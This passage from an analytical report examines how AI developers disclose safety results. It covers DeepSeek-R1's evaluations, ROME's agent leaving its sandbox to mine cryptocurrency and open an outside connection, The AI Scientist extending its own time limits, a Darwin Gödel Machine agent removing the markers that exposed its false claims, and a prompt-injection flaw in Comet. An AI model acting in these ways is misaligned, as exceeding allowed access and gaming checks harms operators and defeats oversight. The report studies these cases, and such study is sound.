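Safety comes up in two short passages. In one, DeepSeek says it rewarded the model for harmlessness as well as helpfulness in the last stage of training, and judged harmlessness on the whole response, including the reasoning before the final answer. It does not define harm or report how well this training worked.

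The other passage reports a loss of accuracy, the only result that the preprint connected with safety. R1 scored 63.7% on a Chinese test of factual knowledge, against 68.0% for DeepSeek-V3, the company's earlier model. DeepSeek attributed the lower score to R1 refusing some questions after its safety training, and thought the model could have scored over 70% without that training. The corresponding discussion in the Nature supplement omits this explanation, so the revision removed at least one useful disclosure.

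DeepSeek trained R1 to be harmless, which counts as a changed method, level five on the disclosure scale. But readers of the January 2025 preprint could not tell how often R1 gave harmful answers to dangerous questions.

The preprint was more informative about reward hacking. DeepSeek considered using neural networks to judge answers from R1-Zero, the experimental model that preceded R1, but found that the model might learn to exploit them. The company instead used fixed rules, such as comparing a final answer with the correct one or running code against tests. As with Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6, this did more to protect the training run than to protect people outside the company.

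### What the referees asked for

*Bring us your LLMs* (2025), Nature's editorial about the DeepSeek-R1 paper, argues that peer review is good for AI models. According to the editorial, the referees pointed out that the paper said too little about safety tests and, for example, did not estimate how easily someone could build an unsafe model on R1. In response, DeepSeek added a section on how it had evaluated R1's safety and how the model compared with its rivals. Scientific American also attributes new details about safety and training data to the referees' comments.

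DeepSeek might have planned to publish safety tests anyway, but the review record makes that less likely because it includes both a reviewer's request for the tests and their addition to the paper. The evidence from NeurIPS, ACL and ICLR doesn't link a particular reviewer's request to a particular disclosure as clearly.

| Subject | January 2025 preprint | Peer-reviewed version |
|---|---|---|
| Training to avoid harm | A short passage | Details of the training data and reward |
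| Harmful answers to direct questions | No results | Results on six public benchmarks and 1,120 of the company's own questions |
| Jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training | Nothing | A warning and test results |
| Further training that removes the safeguards | Nothing | A warning, but no test |
| Reward hacking | A reason for using fixed rules | A fuller account, including a limit on one kind of training |

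The referees had asked about the fourth of these subjects, and DeepSeek's answer was incomplete. The new ethics and safety statement in *DeepSeek-R1* warns that a public model is "vulnerable to further fine-tuning that could compromise inherent safety protections". This warning reaches level three because it names the hazard. To reach level four, DeepSeek would have needed to retrain R1 on harmful examples and report how much training it took to make the model unsafe.

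Less than two weeks after the preprint, outside researchers reported in *Illusory Safety* (Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, 2025) that R1's safeguards were easy to remove. They found the same for models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic that customers could fine-tune.

The peer-reviewed version better explains how DeepSeek trained R1 to avoid harm. The company collected 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe, and used them to train a second model to score R1's answers for safety. DeepSeek limited this safety training to the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because it found that longer training on a model's scores could lead to reward hacking.

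### Two versions of R1

DeepSeek tested R1 on its own and behind the risk-control system from its official service. The system compares each user's question with a list of keywords. If a word matches, the system sends the question and R1's answer to DeepSeek-V3 along with eleven safety standards, and V3's verdict determines whether the system retracts the answer.

Some of these standards, such as the ban on advice about making weapons, would be familiar anywhere. Others require answers to comply with local laws and policies, or forbid explaining how to get around network restrictions, so an answer can count as "unsafe" without being dangerous.

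People who download R1 do not get this risk control system, though DeepSeek published the instructions it gives to V3 and recommended that developers build something similar. The results with risk control apply to DeepSeek's own service, so the results without it are more relevant to anyone who runs the open-weight model, which people had downloaded 10.9 million times by September 2025.

### The results

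The Nature supplement, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, compares R1 with DeepSeek-V3, Anthropic's Claude-3.7-Sonnet, OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5. Newer models have since replaced all of them.

R1 with risk control averaged 95.0 out of 100 on the six public benchmarks, within the range of the four models from other companies (92.2 to 95.3). Without risk control, it averaged 85.9, the lowest score in the comparison. The difference comes entirely from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, on which R1 scored 89.3 with risk control and 35.0 without it. When DeepSeek hid R1's reasoning and judged only the final answer, the score without risk control rose from 35.0 to 58.0, so some of the objectionable material probably appeared only in the reasoning.

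DeepSeek attributes the poor HarmBench result to requests for copyrighted text such as song lyrics. That may explain the HarmBench result, but R1 also did badly on DeepSeek's own test, most of which has nothing to do with copyright. For this test, DeepSeek divided harm into 28 subjects, from gambling to academic ethics, wrote 20 questions in Chinese for each, and translated them into English, for a total of 1,120 questions in the two languages. GPT-4o graded the answers, and its grades matched human ones in more than 95% of a sample.

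| Model | Unsafe answers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 with risk control | 5.3% | 25.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 with risk control | 8.5% | 27.3% |
| o1 | 9.0% | 50.4% |
| Claude-3.7-Sonnet | 10.7% | 3.6% |
| Qwen2.5 | 13.8% | 5.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 alone | 17.6% | 8.1% |
| GPT-4o | 22.0% | 17.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 alone | 25.2% | 5.6% |

On its own, R1 gave an unsafe answer to one question in four. It did worse than V3, although DeepSeek built both on the same base model. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, an outside study from April 2025, had reported some evidence of this difference and asked whether training models to reason makes them less safe. Comparing R1 with V3 can't answer that question, because their training differed in other ways too.

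Risk control reduced R1's unsafe answers by two thirds but made refusals about five times as common. DeepSeek rates a refusal below a safe answer that explains the risk. Claude-3.7-Sonnet did well by that standard, giving few unsafe answers and hardly ever refusing. The other models' results reflect any filters their developers used, so the fairest comparison with closed models is R1 with risk control.

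Jailbreaks widened the gap between R1 with DeepSeek's risk control and R1 without it. Every model without the risk control gave more unsafe answers when the questions came with a jailbreak. Among these, R1 worsened by far the most and answered the large majority of the jailbreak questions unsafely, whereas R1 with risk control refused nearly all of them.

DeepSeek's conclusions are sometimes more favourable than its results. In the supplement, it describes R1 as performing "exceptionally well" on illegal and criminal behaviour, but without risk control R1 gave unsafe answers to 28.9% of those questions, more than any other model. The description fits only the version with risk control, which gave unsafe answers to 6.6%.

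The statement in the main text rates R1's inherent safety as "moderate" and comparable to GPT-4o's. That is roughly right for direct questions and for a version of the test in 50 languages, where R1 alone scored 74.2 out of 100 and GPT-4o scored 75.2. It is wrong for jailbreaks, which GPT-4o resisted much better. The statement warns that jailbreaks can work on R1, but only the supplement shows how much worse R1 did than GPT-4o.

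### A disclosure eight months after release

R1's weights had been public for eight months when these results appeared in Nature, and the review did not change any release decision. At least part of the comparison dates from after R1's release, because Anthropic released Claude-3.7-Sonnet in February 2025 and DeepSeek took four of the six benchmark scores from an independent website that April.

The results still had some practical value. A company that wanted to build a product on R1 in September 2025 could learn that the model needed a filter and see how DeepSeek had written one, though this information would have been more useful in January.

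The paper's critics want more than earlier publication. In *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, an AI governance researcher explains a critical commentary on the paper in the journal *Discover Artificial Intelligence*, calling the safety evaluation "very thorough" but objecting that it is "all static testing", while real attackers keep looking for new ways to get past safeguards. This criticism is fair even of the jailbreak tests, in which DeepSeek combined its questions with attacks written in advance. A person can read a refusal and try something else, so the results probably understate what a determined attacker could do.

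The same critic finds the account of the training data thin. The supplement gives the number of mathematics and coding problems, but not where they came from or whether they had bias or copyright problems. For the base model, DeepSeek discloses only that it used web pages and e-books, mostly in Chinese and English. That is too vague to show what dangerous material the model might have learned from.

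The critic also complains that the paper never discusses who is responsible if R1 produces something harmful. DeepSeek advises adding a filter, which in effect leaves that responsibility to whoever runs the model.

Two of the paper's referees defended the process. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, the site that hosts R1's weights, told Scientific American that without a norm of publicly sharing such information, it is very hard to judge whether these systems pose risks. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, said in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* that the company "basically showed its hand", so that others could check and improve its methods.

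Both are referees and so have some stake in the value of reviewing, but their argument is good. DeepSeek published very unflattering figures about its own model, and readers can see where its conclusions are too generous because the figures appear next to them. The public record also shows that the referees asked for an estimate they never received, and anyone reviewing a similar paper can ask for it again.

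### Whether the practice lasted

The evidence on whether DeepSeek kept up the practice comes mainly from DeepSeek-V3.2, which the company released with open weights in December 2025, less than three months after the Nature paper. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* found no mention of pre-release safety testing in the accompanying document. Transformer acknowledges that DeepSeek may have tested V3.2 without reporting it.

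This also strengthens the case that DeepSeek added a safety evaluation to the R1 paper because referees asked for one. In the same year, the company apparently left one out when it wrote about a similar kind of model without referees. The comparison rests on only one pair of documents, and other things may have changed at DeepSeek between them.

Outsiders again supplied some of the missing results. *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026) tested V3.2 and a sister model, V3.2-Speciale, on requests in areas such as privacy, illegal activity and hate. Without any jailbreak, V3.2 failed 0.33% of the tests and Speciale failed 11.67%, a much higher rate than its peers'. V3.2 itself therefore did well on these tests, even though DeepSeek's document had no safety section. But developers choosing between the two models in December could not learn of the difference from that document, and the benchmark's results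 came out only in February.

Copying R1's safety section would no longer be enough for DeepSeek's newer models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) compares two ways for the model to search for information, one of them "agentic". On 196 easy factual questions, the agentic search won 110 comparisons, lost 43 and tied 43. The R1 tests covered only written answers, so they could not show, for example, whether a model that runs its own searches obeys harmful instructions hidden in a web page.

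Scientific American described R1 as probably the first major language model to go through peer review, and no other company seems to have put a flagship general-purpose model through it since. The eight months between R1's release and its publication in Nature may be one reason, since companies often replace their models faster than that. A company could submit its paper and hold back the weights until the referees had commented, but it would risk losing its lead to competitors.

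Publishing a safety section would be much quicker without a journal. DeepSeek built its 1,120 questions to monitor the safety of its models, so it could have run them on V3.2 before release and added a row of results to the table.

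## ROME and other papers whose authors report their own agent's misbehaviour

DeepSeek published R1's safety results after referees asked for them. A few teams have reported worrying behaviour by their own systems without being asked, in papers meant to show how capable those systems were. The best-known example is *Let It Flow*, which a team linked to the Chinese company Alibaba posted in December 2025 to present its agent model ROME.

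ROME is fairly small, with 30 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active at a time. The abstract says it rivals models with more than 100 billion. Besides the SWE-bench result quoted earlier, the abstract gives a score of 24.72% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of work at a computer's command line. It leaves out the incident in which an agent got out of its sandbox and used Alibaba's hardware to mine cryptocurrency. That incident appears in section 3.1.4, on the composition of the training data.

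### How the team traced the alerts to the agent

The first sign of trouble came early one morning, when Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the team's training servers. The violations included attempts to reach the company's internal network and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining, which earns digital money by running huge numbers of calculations.

The team first suspected a badly configured network or an outside attacker, but the violations recurred over several runs with no clear pattern in their timing. The researchers then compared the firewall's timestamps with their training records and found that the suspicious traffic consistently coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. In the logs from those episodes, they found that the agent had started the actions that caused the traffic.

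In the most striking case, the agent opened a connection to an outside computer that could have let someone bypass the network's defences. It also diverted graphics processors from training to cryptocurrency mining. The team reports that no prompt asked for either action and that the tasks required neither. The paper calls them "instrumental side effects of autonomous tool use" under reinforcement learning.

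The firewall alerts and the training logs are separate records, so their agreement is good evidence that the agent's actions caused the alerts, but much weaker evidence about why it took them. The team published no logs from these episodes, so readers can't rule out, for example, that the agent had come across malicious instructions in a file it was working with.

The agent may not have been ROME. Section 3.1.4 refers only to "the agent". The section begins with the collection of example attempts, for which the team ran several language models, but then attributes the behaviour to reinforcement learning, the stage that trained ROME itself. The second description makes it more likely that the agent was ROME or an early version of it.

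### The response

The team went through the logs for the whole dataset and sorted the problems it found into three categories:

- **Safety and security:** the agent should not cause harm of its own accord or give in to malicious input.
- **Controllability:** it should stay within the limits people set, even in long tasks, and do nothing irreversible without permission.
- **Trustworthiness:** people should be able to audit its actions, and it should not hide side goals or tamper with logs.

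The researchers built training data around these categories. They collected, bought or generated risky scenarios, and an automated system planted them in ordinary tasks through the prompt, the code repository or the agent's tools. In one kind of task, an agent editing code is nudged towards changing a protected system file because that seems the quickest way to finish. They paired such tasks with example solutions that avoided the hazard, for use in later training.

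This counts as a changed method, which is level five on the disclosure scale. But the paper skips level four, because it never reports how often the agent misbehaved. It mentions a "statistical analysis" of the incidents but gives no statistics.

### What the paper leaves out

A count of the violations would have been the most useful addition. The paper says they "recurred intermittently", which could mean one bad episode in a hundred attempts or one in a million, and those rates call for very different precautions. The team could have put a count in context, since it reports training on more than a million recorded attempts and selecting about 2,000 tasks for reinforcement learning.

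The results section gives ROME's scores on 16 tests of coding, tool use and general agent work, none of which measures whether the agent stayed within its permissions. The team also had experts compare ROME with other models on 100 tasks taken from real users. The marking scheme gave 20% of the marks to layout and style but had no separate category for unauthorised actions.

This omission is odd because the team says it built the new safety data for evaluation as well as training, so it had most of what it needed to test ROME with and without the safety training. Nobody outside the team can tell whether that training worked without such a comparison.

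*Let It Flow* also gives two accounts of its sandbox that are hard to reconcile. An earlier section promotes the sandbox software, ROCK, partly for its security, saying that if an agent damages its files, the failure stays inside that agent's sandbox, and that ROCK restricts each sandbox's network access. Section 3.1.4 then describes unsafe behaviour "outside the bounds of the intended sandbox". The paper doesn't explain whether the restrictions failed, were switched off or were added later. Other developers might want to know, since ROCK is also designed to work with training software other than the team's own.

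The paper discusses reward hacking more openly. The team withheld the test files until the agent had finished, so that it could not tailor its work to them. They also had a separate model look for tests that a wrong solution could pass. These precautions mainly protect the quality of training.

There is no sign that the incident affected ROME's release. The paper's conclusion doesn't mention it, and the introduction says ROME is "stably deployed in production" in the team's coding tool. An early version of the model's download page, FutureLivingLab's *iFlow-ROME*, described the project as "under final review" and promised the weights soon. The weights were public by 30 January 2026, under a licence that lets anyone use and modify them, and FutureLivingLab still offered them in June. The final review may have covered safety, but it may equally have been routine paperwork.

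### How the incident became news

The passage drew little attention at first. Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* dates the paper's upload to 31 December 2025, and The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say* (2026) says the team revised it in January. Neither article says whether the December version already contained the passage. If the team added it in January, they disclosed the behaviour after first announcing ROME's scores, but well before any reporter asked about it.

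Wide coverage began in March, after Alexander Long, head of the AI research company Pluralis, quoted the passage on X and called it an "insane sequence of statements buried in an Alibaba tech report". Axios published *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* on 7 March, and Semafor published *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026) two days later.

The OECD's AI incident monitor lists the case, under the title *Alibaba AI Agent ROME Engages in Unauthorized Crypto Mining and Network Tunneling* (2026), at 7 March 2026. That date reflects the press coverage, and the misbehaviour almost certainly happened in 2025. Anyone who used the monitor to count incidents by year would therefore put this one in the wrong year, and would have missed it altogether if Long had not read as far as section 3.1.4.

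The ROME paper gives no motive for the cryptocurrency mining, but reporters supplied their own. According to The Block, the agent apparently decided that more computing power and money would help it complete its tasks. Live Science described mining as a way to get a higher reward. The paper supports neither explanation. ROME's reward depended on passing the tests for each task, and it is hard to see how mining would help with that. Axios and Live Science also reported that the team had tightened the restrictions on ROME, but section 3.1.4 of the paper describes only new training data.

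An X account named FutureLab2025, which seems to belong to the team, then posted a milder version. According to the post, someone had asked a model to investigate unusually high processor use on a server, and the model had simulated a cryptocurrency miner to create a suspicious process. This had all happened inside a strictly isolated sandbox, according to the post, and had affected nothing outside it.

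This is hard to reconcile with the paper, which describes real processors diverted from training and alerts from a firewall outside the sandbox. The post may describe only one of several episodes, or one of the two accounts may be wrong. The paper deserves more weight because it is more detailed and the team wrote it before there was any bad publicity to contain. Publishing a count of the episodes and one log would have settled most of these questions and made the story harder to exaggerate or play down.

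### Three earlier disclosures

Before ROME, *The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) reported something similar. It presented a system from the Japanese company Sakana AI and its university partners that used language models to propose machine-learning experiments, run them and write up the results. The system is now mainly of historical interest, but the paper describes what went wrong with unusual frankness.

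When an experiment took too long, the system sometimes tried to edit the code to extend its own time limit instead of making the experiment faster. In one run, it wrote code that kept relaunching itself until a person stepped in. In another, it saved its progress so often that it filled nearly a terabyte of storage. The paper reports these incidents in its discussion of limitations and ethics, and admits that the system had very little sandboxing. The code is public, and the paper advises users to run it in a sealed-off environment with limited storage and internet access.

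*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that rewrites its own code and keeps an archive of versions to build on. Doing this raised its score on SWE-bench from 20% to 50%. In a side experiment, the researchers tried to stop the agent from falsely claiming that it had used tools. They put markers in its logs to detect these claims. One version removed the markers, despite an instruction to leave them alone, and so got a perfect score without solving the problem.

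The paper presents this as a case of an agent gaming its objective. Its main text also discusses safety, covering sandboxing, time limits and a record of every change the agent made to itself. These precautions were part of the project, not a response to the missing markers, but the record of changes made it easier to find out what had happened.

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a reinforcement-learning method in which a model makes up its own programming problems and learns by solving them. One of the models, based on Meta's Llama 3.1, wrote in its reasoning that it aimed to outsmart other machines and less intelligent humans. *Absolute Zero* calls this an "uh-oh moment" and says that such systems would still need human oversight. This is weaker evidence of danger than the other cases, because the model wrote something alarming but did not break a limit or tamper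 with a check.

| Paper | What happened | Where the authors reported it | What they did about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The AI Scientist* | The system tried to extend its own time limits | Limitations and ethics | Advised users to restrict it |
| *Darwin Gödel Machine* | The agent removed markers that exposed its false claims | Case study in an appendix | Analysed the case; sandboxing was already in place |
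| *Absolute Zero* | A model wrote about outsmarting humans | Introduction and conclusion | Called for oversight and further research |
| *Let It Flow* | The agent left its sandbox and mined cryptocurrency | Section on training data | Built new safety training data |

All four papers reach level three because each names a specific hazard that its authors saw in their own system. None gives the share of attempts in which the hazard occurred. Only ROME describes a change to training made in response.

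### How the teams noticed

In two of the papers, the misbehaviour was noticed because it used a lot of computing resources, as with a runaway program and a terabyte of unwanted files, or because it set off an alarm. ROME's developers learned of the mining from a firewall that protects Alibaba's cloud from attackers, not from any monitoring they had set up for the agent. A university group training a similar agent on its own machines might have no such firewall, and would perhaps notice only that training was running slowly.

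The Darwin Gödel Machine is the exception, because its developers had designed a check for one kind of dishonesty. But the check missed the problem, which they found only by looking at how the agent had got its perfect score. They might not have looked as closely at an agent that took a shortcut and scored a believable 60%.

Published cases therefore probably overrepresent behaviour that is damaging, dramatic or implausibly successful. If the imaginary agent Mender edited its tests, it would not trip a firewall or fill a disk, so the edit might go unnoticed.

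### Why the authors told anyone

All four teams first published their papers as preprints, which don't have to include a safety section. None explained at length why they reported the misbehaviour, so any account of their motives is largely conjecture.

ROME's text gives some support to the idea that the team had a problem to fix. It uses the incident to introduce the new training data and explain why the team needed it. A paper full of technical contributions can present a hazard and its remedy as one more contribution. The team also wrote that current models were "markedly underdeveloped in safety, security, and controllability" and asked other researchers to pay attention to the problem, which suggests real concern.

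A desire for publicity is unlikely to explain why ROME reports the incident. The abstract doesn't mention it, and neither Alibaba nor the researchers immediately responded when Axios and The Block asked for comment. A more cynical explanation is that the incident makes Alibaba Cloud look good, since its firewall caught the agent. That is possible, but the firewall's name is the only evidence for it in the paper.

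Publicity is a better explanation for the disclosure about *The AI Scientist*. Sakana AI's blog post announcing the system included its attempts to change its own limits, under the heading "bloopers". People enjoy stories about machines that outwit their makers, and these stories also make the machine look clever. The phrase "uh-oh moment" probably had a similar appeal. It seems to be a play on the "aha moment" DeepSeek had described a few months earlier, when R1-Zero began to reconsider its answers.

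Some of these disclosures also seem to reflect scientific interest. *The AI Scientist* cites *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, a collection of anecdotes in which evolving programs exploited loopholes their designers had overlooked. Jeff Clune, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, co-wrote that collection as well as *The AI Scientist* and *Darwin Gödel Machine*. For researchers in this tradition, a system that gets around its rules is a result worth publishing. Clune's involvement also means that two of the four disclosures come from overlapping teams, so they are weak evidence of a habit across the field.

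The decision to disclose may have depended as much on how little the authors had to lose as on their motives. None of these disclosures casts much doubt on the paper's main result. Mining cryptocurrency did not raise ROME's score on SWE-bench, and the Darwin Gödel Machine cheated in a side experiment. If the Mender paper reported that its agent had edited its tests, readers would wonder how much of the 61% was real. Four papers are far too few to establish a pattern, but it would not be surprising if authors were most willing to report misbehaviour that left their main result intact.

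### How silence makes an agent look safer

The rate of misbehaviour that readers learn about depends on the agent and on its developers:

reported rate = true rate × share noticed × share disclosed.

Suppose one team's agent misbehaves in 0.5% of attempts, and the team notices 80% of these cases and discloses every one it notices. It reports a rate of 0.4%. A second team's agent misbehaves in 2% of attempts, but the team notices only 10% of the cases and discloses half of those, so it reports 0.1%. The second team's reported rate is a quarter of the first's, even though its agent misbehaves four times as often.

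A team that doesn't look for misbehaviour, or doesn't disclose it, will report no incidents. ROME's paper therefore doesn't show that ROME is more dangerous than rival models whose developers have described none. The ROME team may have had a better firewall or been more honest. Its disclosure led to a week of headlines about a rogue AI, which might persuade other companies to leave similar incidents out of their papers, though there is no direct evidence that it has.

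Outsiders can sometimes correct this omission when an agent's actions reach other people's systems. *Some agents exhibited unintended web-browsing behavior* (Amir, 2026) reports that agents being tested by the Chinese company Tencent made more than 2,600 attempts in 11 days to get past the defences of Alibaba's map service. The agents were trying to find out which gate people used at a zoo. Researchers left them a hidden message, the agents replied, and Tencent admitted that the agents were its own.

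Outsiders cannot leave a message for an agent in a closed training run. OpenAI and Anthropic have published separate reports on incidents involving their agents, but these are also the developers' own accounts.

Even a report of no misbehaviour would help if the authors said how thoroughly they had looked. If a team inspects 1,000 randomly chosen attempts and finds nothing wrong, the true rate is probably below about 0.3%, at the 95% confidence level. This estimate uses a standard rule of thumb, three divided by the number of cases inspected, and assumes that the inspectors would recognise misbehaviour. For a model trained on a million attempts, a rate of 0.3% would still allow up to 3,000 bad ones, but a paper that doesn't mention misbehaviour gives readers no upper limit.

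## What companies publish about the safety of their agents

ROME's developers chose to report an alarming incident in a research paper, but most people who use an agent will never read such a paper. They get a product with a sales page, help documents and perhaps a system card, and the developer decides what those documents contain.

Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, recorded what the developers of 30 prominent agents had made public by 31 December 2025. They found no public information for 135 of the 240 entries about safety (56%).

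### How the researchers built the index

The index has 45 fields for each agent, or 1,350 in total. They include the price, the company behind the product, the tools the agent can use and how a user can stop it. Eight of the 45 fields cover safety: guardrails, sandboxing, the types of risk the developer assessed, internal safety results, testing by outsiders, benchmark scores, schemes for reporting security flaws, and known incidents.

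The researchers used language models to search for candidate products and found 95. To qualify, a product had to pursue complex goals with limited supervision, change things in its environment and handle a range of tasks. It had to be open to the public and usable without programming skills. It also needed some sign of importance, such as 10,000 searches, a developer worth at least $1 billion, or a developer that had signed one of the main industry safety commitments.

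The final 30 include 12 chat products (such as ChatGPT Agent and Claude Code), 5 agents that operate a browser or a whole device, and 13 platforms where businesses build agents for their own work.

Seven of the researchers filled in the entries. Each took certain fields for all 30 agents, so that the same person judged sandboxing, for example, throughout. At least one colleague reviewed every entry, and the team settled 37 discrepancies by discussion. It then used GPT-5.2 to look for errors and gave the companies four weeks to send corrections. Only 23% of the companies replied, and they made substantive comments on only 4 of the 30 agents.

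The researchers read documents and tried out demos but did not test how any agent behaved. They wrote "None found" when they found no public information, and "None" only when they had confirmed that something did not exist. An empty safety field is therefore evidence about what a company published, but little evidence about how dangerous its agent is.

### The gaps in the safety fields

The index had 227 empty fields, most of them about safety. Of the safety fields, 56% were empty, compared with about 8% of the others. The share of empty safety fields was highest for business platforms (66%), followed by browser agents (60%) and chat products (44%).

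| What the researchers found in public | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| A scheme for reporting security flaws | 18 |
| A safety framework, usually for the whole company | 15 |
| Capability benchmark results | 9 |
| Sandboxing or similar isolation | 9 |
| Any information on testing by outsiders | 7 |
| Internal safety results | 5 |
| A system card for the agent itself | 4 |

A company-wide safety framework alone counts as just a general remark about any one agent, which is level two on the disclosure scale. Only the five products with internal safety results come close to level four.

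The figure for outside testing overstates how much of it is documented. Staufer and colleagues report documented tests for only three products: Claude, ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding agent Codex. HubSpot, which sells software to sales and marketing teams, says a security firm tried to break into its agent platform, but gives no methods or results.

Two of the eight safety fields, benchmarks and known incidents, are poor measures of safety disclosure. A benchmark score usually measures an agent's capability rather than its safety, and a product with no known incidents may have had none. At most 21 of the empty entries are for benchmarks and at most 22 are for incidents. Without these two fields, at least 92 of the remaining 180 entries (51%) would still be empty, so the main finding does not depend on them.

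Claude Code, made by Anthropic, was the only product in the index with information in all eight safety fields. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, and Manus, another agent developer, tied for last with one field each. The index records only whether information exists, not how good it is. One of Claude Code's eight entries is a known incident in which attackers used AI to run a cyber espionage campaign. A company that hid its incidents would have had a worse record in the index, which rightly encourages disclosure.

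### A system card for the model and a system card for the agent

Staufer and colleagues give inconsistent counts of the products that have their own system card. In their findings, they count four: ChatGPT Agent, Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. In a case study of ChatGPT Agent, they count only two, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use.

They do not explain the difference, but the entry for Claude Code suggests a possible reason. It relies on the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, one of the models that can run inside Claude Code. That card has a section on the misuse of agents and results from an outside test of tool use. Claude Code is a borderline case because the researchers had decided not to count tests of a model alone as tests of an agent unless the developer put them in context.

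According to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details* page for 2025, 13 of the 30 agents had the greatest autonomy then available. Developers disclosed safety tests of the agent performing tasks for only four of those 13.

A card for the underlying model can't replace these tests, because the agent's behaviour also depends on its tools, memory, permissions and instructions. Four agent systems running GPT-5 behaved very differently from one another in the *Agent Meltdowns* experiments described earlier. Even within one product, Claude Code, users can choose any Claude model and either approve the agent's actions one by one or let it carry out several steps without asking. A card for Opus 4.5 covers tests of only one of those models and cannot cover every choice of permissions.

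Perplexity's browser, Comet, shows what can go wrong outside the model. Once given a task, Comet proceeds without further approval. In 2025 security researchers found that it could treat text on a malicious web page as commands, and that a specially written link could extract data from services the user had connected. Staufer and colleagues found research by Perplexity on how to prevent such attacks, but no safety evaluation of Comet. Testing the model in a chat window would not have involved the connected services.

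It is also unclear who should do the testing. HubSpot's agents run on OpenAI's models, and HubSpot's customers decide what the agents may do without approval. OpenAI cannot foresee what each customer will connect to the agents, HubSpot cannot foresee every use, and the customer cannot inspect the model. Each company could reasonably regard part of the problem as someone else's responsibility.

Model cards are still useful for identifying weaknesses that many agents share. Nearly all the products in the index run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so testing these three families thoroughly helps many buyers. But if Mender, the imaginary coding agent, ran on one of these models, the model's card might show how often the model refused to write malicious code without showing how often Mender edited its own tests.

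### Why the two editions do not show a trend

The *Further Details* page for the first edition of the AI Agent Index (2024) describes 67 systems and concludes that information about developers' safety policies and testing was limited. The second edition, a year later, reached much the same conclusion, but the two editions can't show whether companies had become more or less open.

The 2024 and 2025 editions list different kinds of agent. Most agents in the 2024 edition specialised in software engineering or computer use, and some came from academic groups. The 2025 edition included only ready-made products for general use that had a prominent developer or many users. If academic groups publish less about safety than large companies, removing their agents would make agents as a whole look better documented, even if nobody had published anything new.

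The questions changed too. Excluding four about whether a product qualified, the researchers kept only 9 questions from the 2024 edition unchanged, derived 16 from earlier questions and added 16 new ones. A fair comparison would use only the products in both editions and the questions that stayed the same.

### What developers of open-weight models document

When a company releases a model's weights, other people build the agents, and their only information about the model's safety may be its technical report and download page. Mistakes are also harder to correct once the weights are public. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 after outsiders found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, but it cannot recall copies of its open-weight model gpt-oss.

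*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) examines documents for ten language models, looking for five safeguards that matter particularly for open weights. It covers the most downloaded model from each of the ten organisations that had the most downloads on Hugging Face in October 2025, among those that had released a language model that year.

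| Safeguard | What it involves | Models that report it, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Safe data curation | Keeping dangerous material out of the training data | 6 |
| Tamper-resistant training | Making safeguards harder to remove | 0 |
| Tampering tests | Trying to make the model harmful by further training | 1 |
| Staged deployment | Widening access gradually before releasing the weights | 0 |
| Provenance | Ways to identify the model and trace its modified copies | 0 |

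The exception on tampering was gpt-oss, for which OpenAI published a separate paper. The documents for the image and video models in the review also omitted staged deployment.

Casper and colleagues graded each discussion by length, not substance, so "6 out of 10" includes models with one to three sentences on data curation. They left out ordinary filters because anyone with the weights can switch them off. That makes sense for a study of open-weight safeguards, but it means a company can do a lot of safety work and get no credit. DeepSeek-R1 has a blank row, although its Nature paper contains a long safety evaluation. The researchers warn that a missing mention does not mean the developer did nothing. They add that good methods may not exist yet. That is a reasonable excuse for tamper-resistant training but not for staged deployment, since a company can start with a small group of testers.

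In *EvalSafetyGap*, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) tried to put public evidence on ten open and closed models into one table. They scored each model from 0 to 1 on capability, resistance to a single attack, resistance to 100 attempts, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), privacy, transparency and how easily outsiders could audit it.

Their capability scores all fall between 0.86 and 0.92, but their resistance to 100 attempts ranges from 0.15 to 0.52. Kimi K2, an earlier Moonshot AI model, scores 0.90 against one attempt and 0.20 against 100. That drop would matter a great deal to anyone planning to let strangers send the model messages.

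Ulurmak and Kurban warn that 13 of these 70 scores are estimates and that the rest come from tests with different methods. A second table, which shows where the evidence came from, labels 27 entries "estimated". They say the two labels are distinct, but a reader can easily miss that Kimi K2's score of 0.20, which is unmarked in the table of scores, is listed as estimated in the second table.

The second table lists direct public evidence on repeated attacks for only two of the ten models, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2. But all ten have at least partly reported evidence on capability. Neither table is meant as a ranking, and ten hand-picked models can't establish what is typical.

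### Kimi and GLM on the disclosure scale

*Kimi K2* (2025) describes a model that Moonshot AI trained for agent work, partly by reinforcement learning in real and artificial environments. Its successor, K3, came out in July 2026. In the announcement, Kimi (2026) lists "excessive proactiveness" among K3's limitations. Because the training emphasised long and difficult tasks, K3 may make unexpected decisions for the user when it meets a small problem or an ambiguous request. Kimi advises anyone who needs firm boundaries to write them into the agent's instructions.

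This is a good example of level three because it names a hazard of this particular model, explains where it comes from and suggests a mitigation. But the mitigation is an instruction in a prompt, which agents don't always follow.

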